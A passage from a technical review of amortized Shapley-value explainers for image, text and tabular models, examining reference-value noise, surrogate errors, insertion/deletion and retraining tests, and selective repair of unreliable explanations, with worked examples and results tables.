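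KernelSHAP users rarely run it for that long, though. The shap software defaults to 2,440 samples for 196 features. Covert and colleagues compared this default with explainers trained on labels that used 2,257 samples per image, so that labeling and training together took the same computation as the default. The explainers had lower errors even with a dataset of only 250 images, and their advantage grew with larger datasets. On photographs outside the training set, they were faster than the default and still more accurate for most dataset sizes.

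### Text

Text is harder for both explainers and the samplers that supply the reference values. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained two classifiers built on the language model BERT. One classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other, for the MNLI dataset, classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each token (a word or part of a word) was a feature, and a padding symbol replaced hidden tokens.

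Yang and colleagues first measured how much KernelSHAP's results vary between runs. They explained 500 texts from each dataset five times, changing only the random seed. With 200 subsets per review, two runs had an average Spearman correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five tokens. With 2,000 subsets the correlation was 0.37, and with 8,000 it was 0.63, with 3.7 of the top five tokens in common. Results for the sentence pairs were somewhat more stable, with correlations of 0.24, 0.52 and 0.76 at the same subset counts. Runs agreed less on longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

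The two measures of stability also gave conflicting results in these runs. With 25 subsets per review, the mean squared difference between two runs was 0.00 to two decimals, but their rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. With 200 subsets, the rankings were slightly more consistent, but the mean squared difference rose to 0.82. Judging stability by squared difference alone would therefore favor 25 subsets, even though the resulting rankings were nearly random.

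For reference values, Yang and colleagues used permutation sampling with 25 orders, which they considered the most stable option. They trained a BERT-based explainer on such values and compared it with KernelSHAP and with their own adaptation of FastSHAP. The Spearman correlations with the reference were:

| | Yelp reviews | MNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.24 | 0.35 |
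| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Explainer of Yang and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Second run of the reference sampler | 0.84 | 0.75 |

On reviews, the explainer's accuracy was between that of KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets and KernelSHAP with 8,000. On sentence pairs, it was between that of KernelSHAP with 200 subsets and KernelSHAP with 2,000. One possible reason for the difference is the amount of training data, since there were 25,000 reviews with precomputed values but only 9,815 sentence pairs.

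Twenty-five orders are not enough for the reference sampler to converge. As the last row shows, two of its runs correlate at only 0.84 on reviews and 0.75 on sentence pairs. If the two runs are equally noisy, a perfect explainer would score about √0.84, or 0.92, against one of them on reviews, and 0.87 on sentence pairs. These ceilings are higher than the correlations between runs because only one of the two lists being compared is noisy. Dividing the explainer's scores by the ceilings raises them to roughly 0.67 and 0.48. Noise in the reference therefore explains part of the shortfall, but most of it is the explainer's own error.

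The choice of reference is also open to question for the sentence pairs, because KernelSHAP with 8,000 subsets was about as stable as the reference sampler by rank correlation, and its top five tokens overlapped more between runs (4.1 versus 3.5).

Yang and colleagues also compared the explainer with very short permutation runs. On reviews, three random orders reached a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, about the same as the explainer's 0.61. On sentence pairs, two orders reached 0.41 and the explainer 0.42. The result was similar for FastSHAP on bankruptcy data, where the explainer matched the accuracy of between one and three pairs of orders.

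An explainer that is only as accurate as two or three sampled orders can still improve a short sampling run. The team counted its output as one more sampled order and averaged it with a few real ones. With two real orders, this raised the correlation on reviews from 0.52 to 0.64. With five, it raised the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.71, because the explainer's output made up less of the average.

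FastSHAP's poor scores in this study conflict with the finding that it is about as accurate as regression at equal compute. The image comparison deserves more weight because it matched the two methods' total computation. Yang and colleagues could fit only small batches and 32 subsets per text into GPU memory, and they describe the resulting training signal as unstable. Their result shows that FastSHAP is difficult to train on long texts with limited hardware, but it doesn't show that FastSHAP's loss function is inferior.

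The squared errors in this study should be treated with caution. For reviews, the paper reports a mean squared error of 0.0000045 for the explainer and 0.0066 between two runs of the reference sampler. These two figures cannot be on the same scale. The average squared difference between two independent runs is twice the variance of one run, so the variance here would be 0.0033. Because an explainer's output is fixed in advance, its average squared distance from a new run cannot be smaller than that variance. For sentence pairs, the same minimum is 0.0095 and the explainer's error is 0.0096, which would make the explainer almost perfect, yet its rank correlation is only about half the ceiling. The rankings are safer evidence, and Yang and colleagues treat Spearman correlation as the main measure.

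When the team retrained the explainer on all the data with different random seeds, the versions' predictions had a correlation with each other of 0.76 on reviews and 0.77 on sentence pairs, well above their correlation with the reference, especially for sentence pairs. Noise in the reference explains part of the gap, but even after correcting for it, the retrained explainers resembled one another more than they resembled the Shapley values. They must have shared many errors, so agreement between retrained explainers is a poor substitute for comparison with a long sampling run.

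### Errors in the reference values

The variance of an unbiased reference adds to the explainer's measured squared error, but it matters less when the explainer's own error is large. In *Stochastic Amortization*, the explainer that was as accurate as 20,000 samples had about fifty times the squared error of the million-sample reference, so noise in the reference added only about 2% to the measured error. Paired KernelSHAP matched ViT Shapley after 40,000 runs, and the reference used 300,000 to 1.2 million, so its noise would have added between 3% and 13%. Sampling noise is therefore not the main reason ViT Shapley's correlation stopped near 0.8.

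The equivalent number of model runs is less sensitive to this problem. If the sampler's runs are separate from those that produced the reference, noise in the reference adds the same amount to the squared errors of the explainer and the sampler, so the two errors are still equal at the same number of runs.

A test on only 100 images can also miss rare failures. If an explainer fails badly on one image in a hundred, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such image, in which case the average won't reflect those failures.

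Longer runs and more images would reduce these problems but would not reveal errors in the value function. When the explainer learns from a surrogate and the reference sampler runs on the same surrogate, both estimate the surrogate's Shapley values.

Suppose the shop trains a surrogate for its fraud model, and the surrogate fails to learn that a new card is suspicious on its own. It outputs 0 instead of 0.3 when given the card alone or the card and the address, but it is correct for every other subset. The surrogate's Shapley values are 0.25 for the card, 0.35 for the hour and 0 for the address. A well-trained explainer outputs these values, and a long KernelSHAP run on the surrogate converges to them. The measured error is therefore zero, every correlation is perfect, and the values add up to the correct prediction of 0.6. But the explanation ranks the hour above the card, when the correct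 values are 0.4 for the card and 0.2 for the hour.

Most of the results in this section share this limitation. FastSHAP's main tabular comparison used surrogates. Zhang and colleagues evaluated all their methods with the same surrogate, even though the models they wanted to explain were trees. ViT Shapley's reference values came from a classifier that Covert, Kim and Lee had fine-tuned to cope with missing patches. These studies measure how well an explainer learned a surrogate's Shapley values, but not how well the surrogate represents the original model.

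Covert, Kim and Lee tested their surrogates separately. They removed random patches using several methods and measured how much the predictions differed from those for the whole image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods changed the predictions little. When more were missing, the predictions changed much more for classifiers without fine-tuning than for fine-tuned ones. The test can rank surrogates, but it can't give the error of the best one, because removing patches also removes real information. Even a perfect surrogate's predictions would change, by an amount nobody knows exactly.

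Some designs avoid this problem. In FastSHAP's tests with marginal and baseline value functions, both the explainer and the reference used the original model. The text study also used the original model, putting padding symbols directly into the classifier's input. Such a reference describes how the original model responds to altered inputs, including inputs unlike any in its training data. In an additional experiment, Covert, Kim and Lee instead trained the explained model with random masking from the start, so that it could handle missing patches without a separate surrogate.

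If a surrogate is unavoidable, one could train a second one with a different random seed and run the reference sampler on that. The measured explainer error would then include mistakes that the two surrogates do not share, but not mistakes that both make, perhaps because some combinations of features are rare in the data.

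## Insertion and deletion tests

Most papers on image explainers rely on insertion and deletion tests, which need less computation than long sampling runs and don't require reference values. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, inserting the top-ranked features first should raise the model's output quickly, and deleting them first should make it fall sharply.

For each input, researchers sort the features from the highest attributed value to the lowest. In an insertion test, they hide all the features, reveal them one at a time in that order, and record the model's output after each step. In a deletion test, they start from the complete input and hide the features in the same order. The score is the area under the curve of recorded outputs, averaged over many inputs. A good ranking gives a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion. *OrdShap* (2025) distinguishes these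 tests from inclusion and exclusion tests, which follow the same steps but measure how often the model still predicts the class it predicted for the complete input.

In the three-feature fraud game, the exact Shapley values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 put the card first, the hour second and the address last:

| | Start | After card | After hour | After address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
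| Deletion | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

We use the average of the four outputs as a simple version of the area. An explainer that outputs 0.35, 0.25 and 0 ranks the features in the same order, so it produces the same two curves and the same scores. Explainer A from the previous section, which exaggerated the differences and output 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3, also produces the same curves and scores. Explainer B, which gave the hour a slightly higher value than the card, does worse on both tests (0.325 and 0.225), although its squared error is less than a seventh of A's.

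Inserting or deleting features in random order gives an average score of 0.267 on both tests. The averages are equal because random deletion leaves a random set of features, just as random insertion does. This makes 0.267 a convenient baseline for the results below.

Even exact Shapley values do not always get the best score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves that sorting by Shapley value is optimal for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression, but not in general. Redundant features can make this order suboptimal. Suppose another fraud model raises the score by 0.4 if the card is foreign, the address is foreign, or both, and adds 0.15 for a large amount. The Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15. Inserting the features in that order gives scores of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.55, an average of 0.338. Moving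 the amount up to second place raises the average to 0.375, because the second foreign feature adds nothing to the first. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the Shapley order wins (0.313 against 0.375), because the score stays high until both foreign features are gone. The best ranking therefore differs between the two tests, and only one of the two rankings can match the Shapley values.

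### FastSHAP's split result

Jethani and colleagues ran inclusion and exclusion tests on two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using 1,000 images, each divided into 196 patches. To score the rankings, they trained a separate evaluation model to imitate the classifier on images with random patches hidden. They compared FastSHAP with two versions of KernelSHAP, one using FastSHAP's surrogate and one replacing hidden patches with zeros. They also compared it with other methods, including GradCAM, a fast method that builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network.

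| | CIFAR-10 exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 inclusion (higher is better) | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The 95% confidence intervals are ±0.01 or ±0.02, so random variation in the choice of images does not explain the CIFAR-10 results. FastSHAP does clearly better on exclusion, as does KernelSHAP with the surrogate on inclusion. Jethani and colleagues find the same split when they measure the log-odds of the predicted class instead of accuracy.

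Both methods estimate the Shapley values of the same surrogate. If their estimates were exact, they would produce the same ranking and tie on both tests, so the gaps must come from errors in their estimates.

KernelSHAP's errors are mostly sampling noise. Jethani and colleagues ran it at the software's default of 2,440 subsets and described its heat maps as noisy. Such noise changes the middle of a ranking more than the top, where the values are large enough to stand out. An accurate top may be enough for an inclusion test, since a few good patches can be enough to recognise an object. Noise matters more in an exclusion test, because any informative patch ranked too low stays visible and may keep the object recognisable.

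Smoothness could add to the effect. FastSHAP's explainer is a convolutional network, so its outputs for neighbouring patches depend on overlapping parts of the image and tend to be similar. Neighbouring patches also tend to show similar things, much like the two foreign features in the example above. Removing patches in the order of a smooth ranking takes out a whole dog's head at once, which is good for exclusion, but inserting them in that order starts with several patches of the same ear. In a noisy ranking, the top patches are scattered over the dog. GradCAM's results fit this account, since its maps are also smooth and it comes close to FastSHAP on Imagenette exclusion but falls behind on inclusion.

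Noise does not help by itself, though. KernelSHAP with zeros used the same default settings and did worse than the surrogate version on all four tests. Its value function describes how the classifier responds to blacked-out patches, while the evaluation model was trained to handle missing patches. Running KernelSHAP for much longer on the same images would be the most direct check of the role of noise. If noise is the cause, KernelSHAP's exclusion score should fall towards FastSHAP's or below it.

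The missing efficiency correction is a less likely explanation. Jethani and colleagues left it out for images, but applying it to a finished network cannot change a ranking. Its absence could only matter through training, where the correction made the tabular explainers more accurate. A less accurate explainer would normally do worse on both tests, so the omission doesn't explain why FastSHAP won one and lost the other.

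Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because it is the only one that does well on both tests. The inclusion score minus the exclusion score supports this conclusion, at 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on Imagenette for FastSHAP, against 0.32 and 0.21 for KernelSHAP with the surrogate. But we can't tell from these results which method is closer to the exact values, because KernelSHAP's errors are mostly random and FastSHAP's are mostly systematic, and the two kinds affect the curves differently.

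Using only one of the tests is riskier still. *FW-Shapley* (2025) describes a later one-pass explainer and compares it with FastSHAP on images by inclusion score alone. The paper's stated reason is that true values are impractical to obtain for high-dimensional data. A noisy KernelSHAP run using 2,440 subsets beat FastSHAP on the inclusion test.

### ViT Shapley and the random baseline

Covert, Kim and Lee included random rankings in their tests of ViT Shapley, which makes the scores much easier to interpret. They tracked the probability of the true class on 1,000 photographs from ImageNette and 1,000 X-rays from MURA, a collection of bone and joint images labelled normal or abnormal. The classifier had called all of the X-rays abnormal. The strongest competing methods were RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that leave a patch visible, and layer-wise relevance propagation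 (LRP) and plain gradients, which both trace the output back through the network.

| | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Best rival | 0.977 (RISE) | 0.779 (LRP) | 0.957 (RISE) | 0.537 (gradients) |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

Inserting patches in random order scores 0.951 on ImageNette, because the objects are large and the classifier recognises them from scattered patches. A perfect ranking could therefore gain at most 0.049 over a random one. ViT Shapley scores 0.985, a gain of 0.034, and RISE gains 0.026. Most of ViT Shapley's score comes from the photographs being easy to classify, so 0.985 is not evidence of near-perfect accuracy.

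Methods have more room to improve on a random ranking in the deletion test than in the insertion test. On the MURA X-ray dataset, ViT Shapley lowered the score by 0.54 from the random level, while the best competing method lowered it by 0.31. Signs of a fracture may occupy only a small part of an X-ray, so a good ranking can lead to their early removal.

When the explanation concerns a class that the image does not show, insertion scores have more room to differ than deletion scores. For the nine wrong classes on ImageNette, a random order scores only 0.005, so deletion scores can barely fall below it. On insertion, ViT Shapley reached 0.093, against 0.023 for RISE. On a third dataset, of cats and dogs, ViT Shapley and RISE nearly tied on insertion for the true class (0.945 and 0.946), while ViT Shapley had the best deletion score, 0.388 against 0.466 for LRP.

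These leads are large and fairly consistent, but the comparison favors ViT Shapley in one respect. The same fine-tuned classifier scored the rankings and supplied the value function for training the explainer, whereas RISE blacked out patches. The gap between the two KernelSHAP versions in the FastSHAP tests suggests that such a mismatch can worsen exclusion scores by about 0.1 on CIFAR-10, even with a separate evaluation model.

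The tests also don't compare ViT Shapley with any method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. The results show that ViT Shapley finds influential patches better than other fast methods, but they provide little evidence of how close its estimates are to the exact values. In the direct comparison, its
correlation with long KernelSHAP runs was only about 0.8.

### Testing the sizes of the values

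Two related tests use the values themselves as well as their order. Researchers hide random sets of features, add up the values attributed to the hidden features, and correlate these sums with the drops in the model's output. Sensitivity-n uses sets of a fixed size n, while the faithfulness correlation uses sets of all sizes.

In the fraud game with n = 2, hiding the card and the hour lowers the score by 0.6, hiding the card and the address by 0.5, and hiding the hour and the address by 0.3. The exact Shapley values predict drops of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual drops. The values 0.35, 0.25 and 0, which score the same as the exact ones on insertion and deletion, give a correlation of 0.91.

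However, a correlation does not depend on scale, and with n fixed, adding a constant to every feature's value does not change it either. Explainer A's values are the exact ones stretched around their average, so A also scores 0.98. The faithfulness correlation partly detects this exaggeration, because a constant added to every feature's value counts for more in larger sets. On that measure, A scores 0.89 and the exact values score 0.98. Doubling every value would still leave the score unchanged, but an efficiency check would detect it.

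Mixing sizes has its own drawback, because hiding more features usually lowers the output more, whichever features they are. In the fraud game, an explanation that gives every feature 0.2 has a faithfulness correlation of 0.87, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. This effect probably explains why SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a faithfulness correlation of 0.703 on ImageNette despite being barely better than random on deletion, with 0.942. ViT Shapley's correlation was 0.711, and the difference was within the margin of error. For the wrong classes, whose probability tends to rise as patches disappear, SmoothGrad's correlation was −0.683, while ViT Shapley's was 0.672. ViT Shapley's efficiency correction guarantees that its values have the right total, and getting the sign of that total right may account for most of the difference on the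 wrong classes.

Sensitivity-n avoids this problem, and Covert, Kim and Lee found that ViT Shapley did best on it overall. Leave-one-out, which scores each patch by how much the classifier's output drops when only that patch is missing, did better at one end of the range of subset sizes. The result is encouraging but not very independent, because ViT Shapley is already trained to make its values add up to the same classifier's outputs on random subsets.

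### Inputs with holes in them

The most common objection to all these tests is that partly hidden inputs are unfamiliar to the classifier. A photograph with half its patches blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may drop for that reason rather than because important evidence is missing. The filler can even add evidence. Hama and colleagues recount that the inventors of the insertion test used a blurred background because an oval of real pixels on plain grey might make a classifier detect a balloon.

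Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the filler, while the insertion ranking was more stable. However, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which it was still fairly normal. The stability of the insertion ranking may therefore reflect how quickly a method makes the image recognisable again.

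The problem arises even in a linear model. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, which is also its Shapley value for a zero baseline. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value. Picard and colleagues prove that different explanation methods are optimal in the two cases. Exact Shapley values for one filler can therefore get a mediocre score under another, even when features don't interact. For this sort of reason, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats such scores as complementary evidence.

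One response is to fine-tune the classifier on images with random patches missing, as Covert, Kim and Lee did. The model has then seen hidden patches in training, but its mistakes still affect the test. For example, the faulty surrogate from the previous section failed to learn that a new card is suspicious on its own, and its Shapley values wrongly rank the hour above the card. When the same surrogate scores the rankings, the wrong order does better than the right one on both insertion (0.325 to 0.3) and deletion (0.15 to 0.175, where lower is better).

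A separate evaluation model, such as the one Jethani and colleagues used, avoids this as long as it makes different mistakes. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) also fine-tune with random masks, and they limit how much the test may remove so that its inputs stay within the range used in fine-tuning. To check whether this helps, they replaced six increasing proportions of a reasonable explanation with noise and tested whether each method ranked the six versions correctly. For GradCAM explanations on CIFAR-100, an ordinary removal test ranked them largely backwards, with a correlation of −0.81 with the correct order. F-Fidelity's correlation was 0.60, and on several other tasks it recovered the order perfectly. This is a fair check of whether a test detects gross damage, but distinguishing a good explainer from a slightly better one is harder.

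### Retraining and what the holes reveal

The third reply is to retrain the classifier on images with the top-ranked features removed. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this test in 2019 and called it remove and retrain, or ROAR. They reasoned that if the retrained model is still accurate, the explanation missed important features. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls directly for unfamiliar inputs, but each point on the curve requires training a new model.

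A retrained classifier can also learn from which patches are missing. Covert, Kim and Lee removed the patches that ViT Shapley and other methods ranked highest in ImageNette images and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They used four types of model: the fine-tuned classifier, a separate evaluator, a retrained classifier, and a retrained classifier without positional embeddings, the signals that give a transformer the location of each patch. ViT Shapley caused the fastest fall with the first two, but several other methods caused a faster fall with the third.

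Covert, Kim and Lee attribute this to leaked information. In both the training and test images, they had chosen which patches to remove using the explanation for the image's true class. If an explainer locates the object precisely, removing those patches leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and a round hole may be enough to identify a golf ball. Without positional embeddings, the retrained model had no information about where the gaps were, and ViT Shapley again caused the fastest fall, at least when few patches were missing.

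The same leak raises an explainer's score in insertion tests, where higher accuracy is better, so ViT Shapley's lead in those tests under ordinary retraining is weak evidence by itself. Its lead without positional embeddings is better evidence, but a transformer that ignores position is quite different from the model users wanted to explain.

A second leak involves negative values. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that removing features from the highest value down leaves the most negative ones until last. A patch can have a negative value because it suggests another class even more strongly than the right one. A patch of fur may lower the probability of one dog breed by favouring another, but a retrained model can still use it to tell dogs from churches. Shapley values can be negative, so the problem applies to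 them too. It might also help explain why ViT Shapley's advantage without positional embeddings held only when few patches were removed, since negative patches make up a growing share of those that remain.

Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on three image datasets with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random. When the researchers instead kept the top-ranked features and retrained on those, integrated gradients came first on every dataset, as they had expected from its theory. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They also replaced full retraining with brief fine-tuning of the classifier's last layer, which they reported was about 100 times faster.

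Agreement with expectation is weak evidence, because nobody knew the correct ranking of the methods. The noise experiment in F-Fidelity has a known correct ranking, and it supports the change on CIFAR-100 images but not on sensor data from boilers. ROAR put the six CIFAR-100 GradCAM explanations in almost exactly reverse order, while every test that kept the top-ranked features got the order right. On the boiler data, removal tests recovered the order almost perfectly, but ROAR's keeping version had a correlation of only 0.36 with the correct order.

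Retraining also changes what the test measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that a test with retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a specific input. The retrained model may use features that the explained model ignored, and an explainer should not score lower for leaving those out.

### High scores without Shapley values

The clearest evidence that better scores don't necessarily mean more accurate Shapley values comes from an explainer trained on the scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a one-pass network called Ra-NEM directly to make the insertion area large and the deletion area small. At each training step, Ra-NEM ranks the pixels, a random number of the top-ranked pixels stay visible, and the loss falls if the classifier's probability for the original class is high. Across four image classifiers, Ra-NEM's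 average score (insertion minus deletion) was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.343 for Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values.

Ra-NEM ranks pixels by importance and does not estimate their Shapley values. Møller and colleagues state that only the order of its outputs has meaning, so the outputs need not add up to the prediction, and a pixel with twice the value of another need not matter twice as much. Ra-NEM is a sensible tool for someone who wants a short list of important pixels, but on one of the four classifiers it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

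*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which also optimises the insertion curve directly, describes a high insertion score as evidence that the retained pixels are enough to drive the class probability along one particular sequence of images. A Shapley value averages over all sequences. Because the insertion score covers only one, an explainer could encode the predicted class in its choice of pixels. No removal score establishes that the explanation helps the person reading it.

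A good score still rules out some failures. If ViT Shapley's rankings had been unrelated to what the classifier uses, its MURA deletion score would have been near 0.847, the score for random rankings, instead of 0.307. But the score doesn't measure how far the predictions are from the exact Shapley values, because it ignores the sizes of the values and because the exact ranking's score is usually unknown.

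Researchers could measure that missing score by also running the tests on reference values, such as those from the long KernelSHAP runs on Covert, Kim and Lee's 100 photographs. If an explainer scored much worse than the reference values on the same images and evaluation model, its ranking errors would be large enough to matter. If it scored the same, its ranking errors would have little effect on these curves, though the sizes of its values could still be wrong. An explainer could even score higher than the reference values, as the wrong ranking did on insertion in the foreign-card example, but this would be a sign of error in its values rather than extra accuracy.

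## Errors on individual and rare inputs

An amortized explainer can be much less accurate on a single input than it is on average. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a classifier labeled negative. The review calls a pizza better than most chain pizza but "not amazing on the cheese". A long KernelSHAP run identified "not amazing" as a reason for the label, but the amortized explainer missed those words and wrongly flagged "Better than". Its mean squared error on this review was 0.31, almost three times its average over all the test reviews. Combining its explanation with one from a short sampling run reduced the error to 0.07.

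They measured errors on four datasets. Adult contains census records with 12 features, and News contains online articles with 58. The other two are text: Yelp reviews, and Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. They took 4,000 inputs from each dataset, trained the explainers on half of them, and kept a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. For reference values, they ran KernelSHAP to convergence on the tabular data and used about 8,000 model runs per text. They then picked out the half of the inputs with the most reliable explanations, using warning signals that don't need the reference values:

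| | Average error, all inputs | Half judged most reliable | Other half (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The overall average is midway between the averages of two equal halves, so the other half of the Adult inputs has an average error of about 2 × 0.014 − 0.003 = 0.025. This is approximate because the paper rounds its figures and a threshold set on the calibration inputs splits the test inputs only roughly in half.

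On Adult and Toxigen, the half of inputs that the warning signal ranks as less reliable has about eight times the error of the other half. The ratio is about two on Yelp and 1.6 on News. A small ratio can mean that errors vary little between inputs or that the signal poorly separates high-error inputs from low-error ones.

These explainers were fairly weak, so the figures may not apply as well to better ones. Each learned from only 2,000 inputs, and the text explainers were linear functions of the language model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). On Yelp, their average rank correlation with the reference values was about 0.2. Yang and colleagues reached 0.61 on Yelp reviews with 25,000 training examples, although they used a different reference.

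### Predicting which explanations are wrong

Disagreement among retrained explainers is one warning signal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained 20 copies of each explainer with different random seeds. For each input, they calculated the variance of each feature's predicted Shapley value across the copies, then averaged the variances over the features. Suppose that in the fraud game half of the copies give the card 0.45, the hour 0.15 and the address 0, and the other half give them 0.35, 0.25 and 0. The variances are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0, so the signal is about 0.0017.

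This signal fails when all the copies make the same mistake. If all 20 output 0.2 for the card and 0.4 for the hour when the correct values are the other way round, the signal is still zero. The copies' average squared error is noise plus bias, like the error of sampled labels. The signal measures only the noise. Shared mistakes are likely because the copies have the same architecture, training inputs and labels. In the text study by Yang and colleagues, retrained explainers agreed with one another more than with the reference values.

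The problem could be worse for the linear text explainers in *Selective Explanations*. Squared error has no separate local minima when the fitted function is linear, so copies trained for long enough with different seeds would make nearly the same predictions. Any disagreement between them would then mostly come from unfinished training.

The other warning signal comes from a second network that predicts the error. For each training input, the researchers computed the squared distance between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate, and trained the network to predict this distance from the input. For text, the network received the average of the token embeddings. This network can learn to detect a mistake that all the copies share, if the mistake is common enough in the training data.

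However, the network learns to predict the explainer's error plus the noise in the sampled estimates. In the fraud game, even a perfect explanation has an average squared distance of 0.02 from estimates based on one random order. For a payment whose features don't interact, every order gives the exact values, so an explanation that is off by 0.1 on two features also has a distance of 0.02. The network would learn to predict 0.02 for both payments, even though only the second explanation is wrong. Averaging more orders reduces this problem, and it matters less if the explainer also tends to make larger errors on inputs with noisier estimates.

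The second network is also trained on the same inputs as the explainer. If the explainer fits those inputs better than new ones, the second network will predict errors that are too small for new inputs. This does little harm if it shrinks all the predictions equally, because only their order determines which inputs get repaired. It does more harm if the explainer has memorised a few odd inputs, because the second network would then predict small errors for similar new ones.

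Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared both signals with an oracle that sorts the test inputs by their actual errors, the best possible ordering. Both signals separated good explanations from bad ones on all four datasets. On the two text datasets, the second network did almost as well as the oracle.

The oracle sorts inputs by squared error, and here too a low squared error can come with a poor rank correlation. On Adult and Yelp, inputs with small squared errors also tended to have accurate rankings, and selecting by the signals found those inputs as well. This was not true on News and Toxigen, so even selecting by the oracle would have kept some explanations with inaccurate rankings. Someone who cares mainly about rankings could train the second network to predict rank correlation instead, as the paper suggests.

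### Mixing in a short sampling run

When a warning signal is high, the obvious response is to discard the explainer's output and sample. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the two:

repaired values = λ × explainer's output + (1 − λ) × sampled estimate

They divide the calibration inputs into groups with similar warning signals. For each group, they choose the λ that brings the repaired values closest, on average, to a second sampled estimate for the same inputs. Noise in the second estimate doesn't raise or lower λ on average, as long as it is independent of the noise in the first.

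If the explainer's squared error is E and the sampled estimate is unbiased with noise N, the mixture's average squared error is λ²E + (1 − λ)²N. This is smallest when λ = N/(E + N), where it equals EN/(E + N), which is less than either E or N. If the explainer outputs 0.3, 0.3 and 0 in the fraud game, its squared error is 0.02, the same as the noise of one random order, so the best weight is one half. The mixture's error is then 0.02 for the half of the orders that give (0.3, 0.3, 0) and zero for the half that give (0.5, 0.1, 0), so its average error is 0.01.

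The weight suits the group as a whole but can be wrong for a particular input. If the explainer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for this payment, its squared error is 0.08. With a weight of one half, the mixture has an average error of 0.025, which is worse than using the sampled order alone. The repair will therefore correct too little when the explainer's error on an input is much larger than the warning signal suggests.

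In the experiments, the short run used 32 KernelSHAP subsets for tabular data and 12 random orders for text. On Adult and Yelp, it was more accurate than the explainer, and the mixture was more accurate than either. On News and Toxigen, the short run was less accurate than the explainer, so switching to it made the explanations worse, but the mixture still improved them. The short run did poorly on News because 32 subsets are too few to determine separate values for 58 features.

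The mixture had lower squared error than plain sampling on all four datasets, but its advantage mostly disappeared when measured by rank correlation. On every dataset, the short sampling runs ranked features about as well as the explainers or better, and the mixture did about as well as the short runs. For someone who only needs the top few features, plain sampling on the flagged inputs would work nearly as well.

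Repairing a fifth of the inputs also improved the worst explanations on every dataset, by both squared error and rank correlation. On Yelp, the worst 4% after the repair had a higher rank correlation than the worst 10% before it, and on Adult the improvement was even clearer. The average rank correlation on Yelp rose from 0.2 to more than 0.3. If only the repaired fifth changed, the rank correlation for those reviews must have risen by about 0.5 on average.

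Each dataset had only 1,000 test inputs, so the worst 4% are 40 inputs, and they may not be the same 40 before and after the repair. The warning signal may have missed some of the inputs that are worst after the repair. Repairing more inputs would fix more of these, but it would require more runs of the explained model.

### Hard inputs and rare inputs

*Selective Explanations* ranks inputs by error but doesn't report how common they are. Inputs with large errors aren't necessarily rare, since most of the shop's customers might trigger a complicated interaction between features that is hard to explain. A rare input can also be easy to explain if its features act separately. Rare inputs may still tend to have larger errors, because the explainer sees few similar examples and its mistakes on them barely change the average loss.

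However, rare inputs may strongly influence training when they belong to a rare class. If a model scores nearly every payment close to zero, ordinary payments have tiny Shapley values, while the few suspicious ones have large values. A squared-error loss then depends mostly on the suspicious payments.

Results on software-defect data fit this second account. In *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, Alkhatib and Boström tested FastSHAP on ten tabular datasets with boosted-tree models. FastSHAP's average rank correlation with converged KernelSHAP values was about 0.6 or higher on seven datasets, but only 0.311 on Churn, 0.299 on PC2 and 0.198 on MC1. PC2 and MC1 describe software modules, very few of which have defects.

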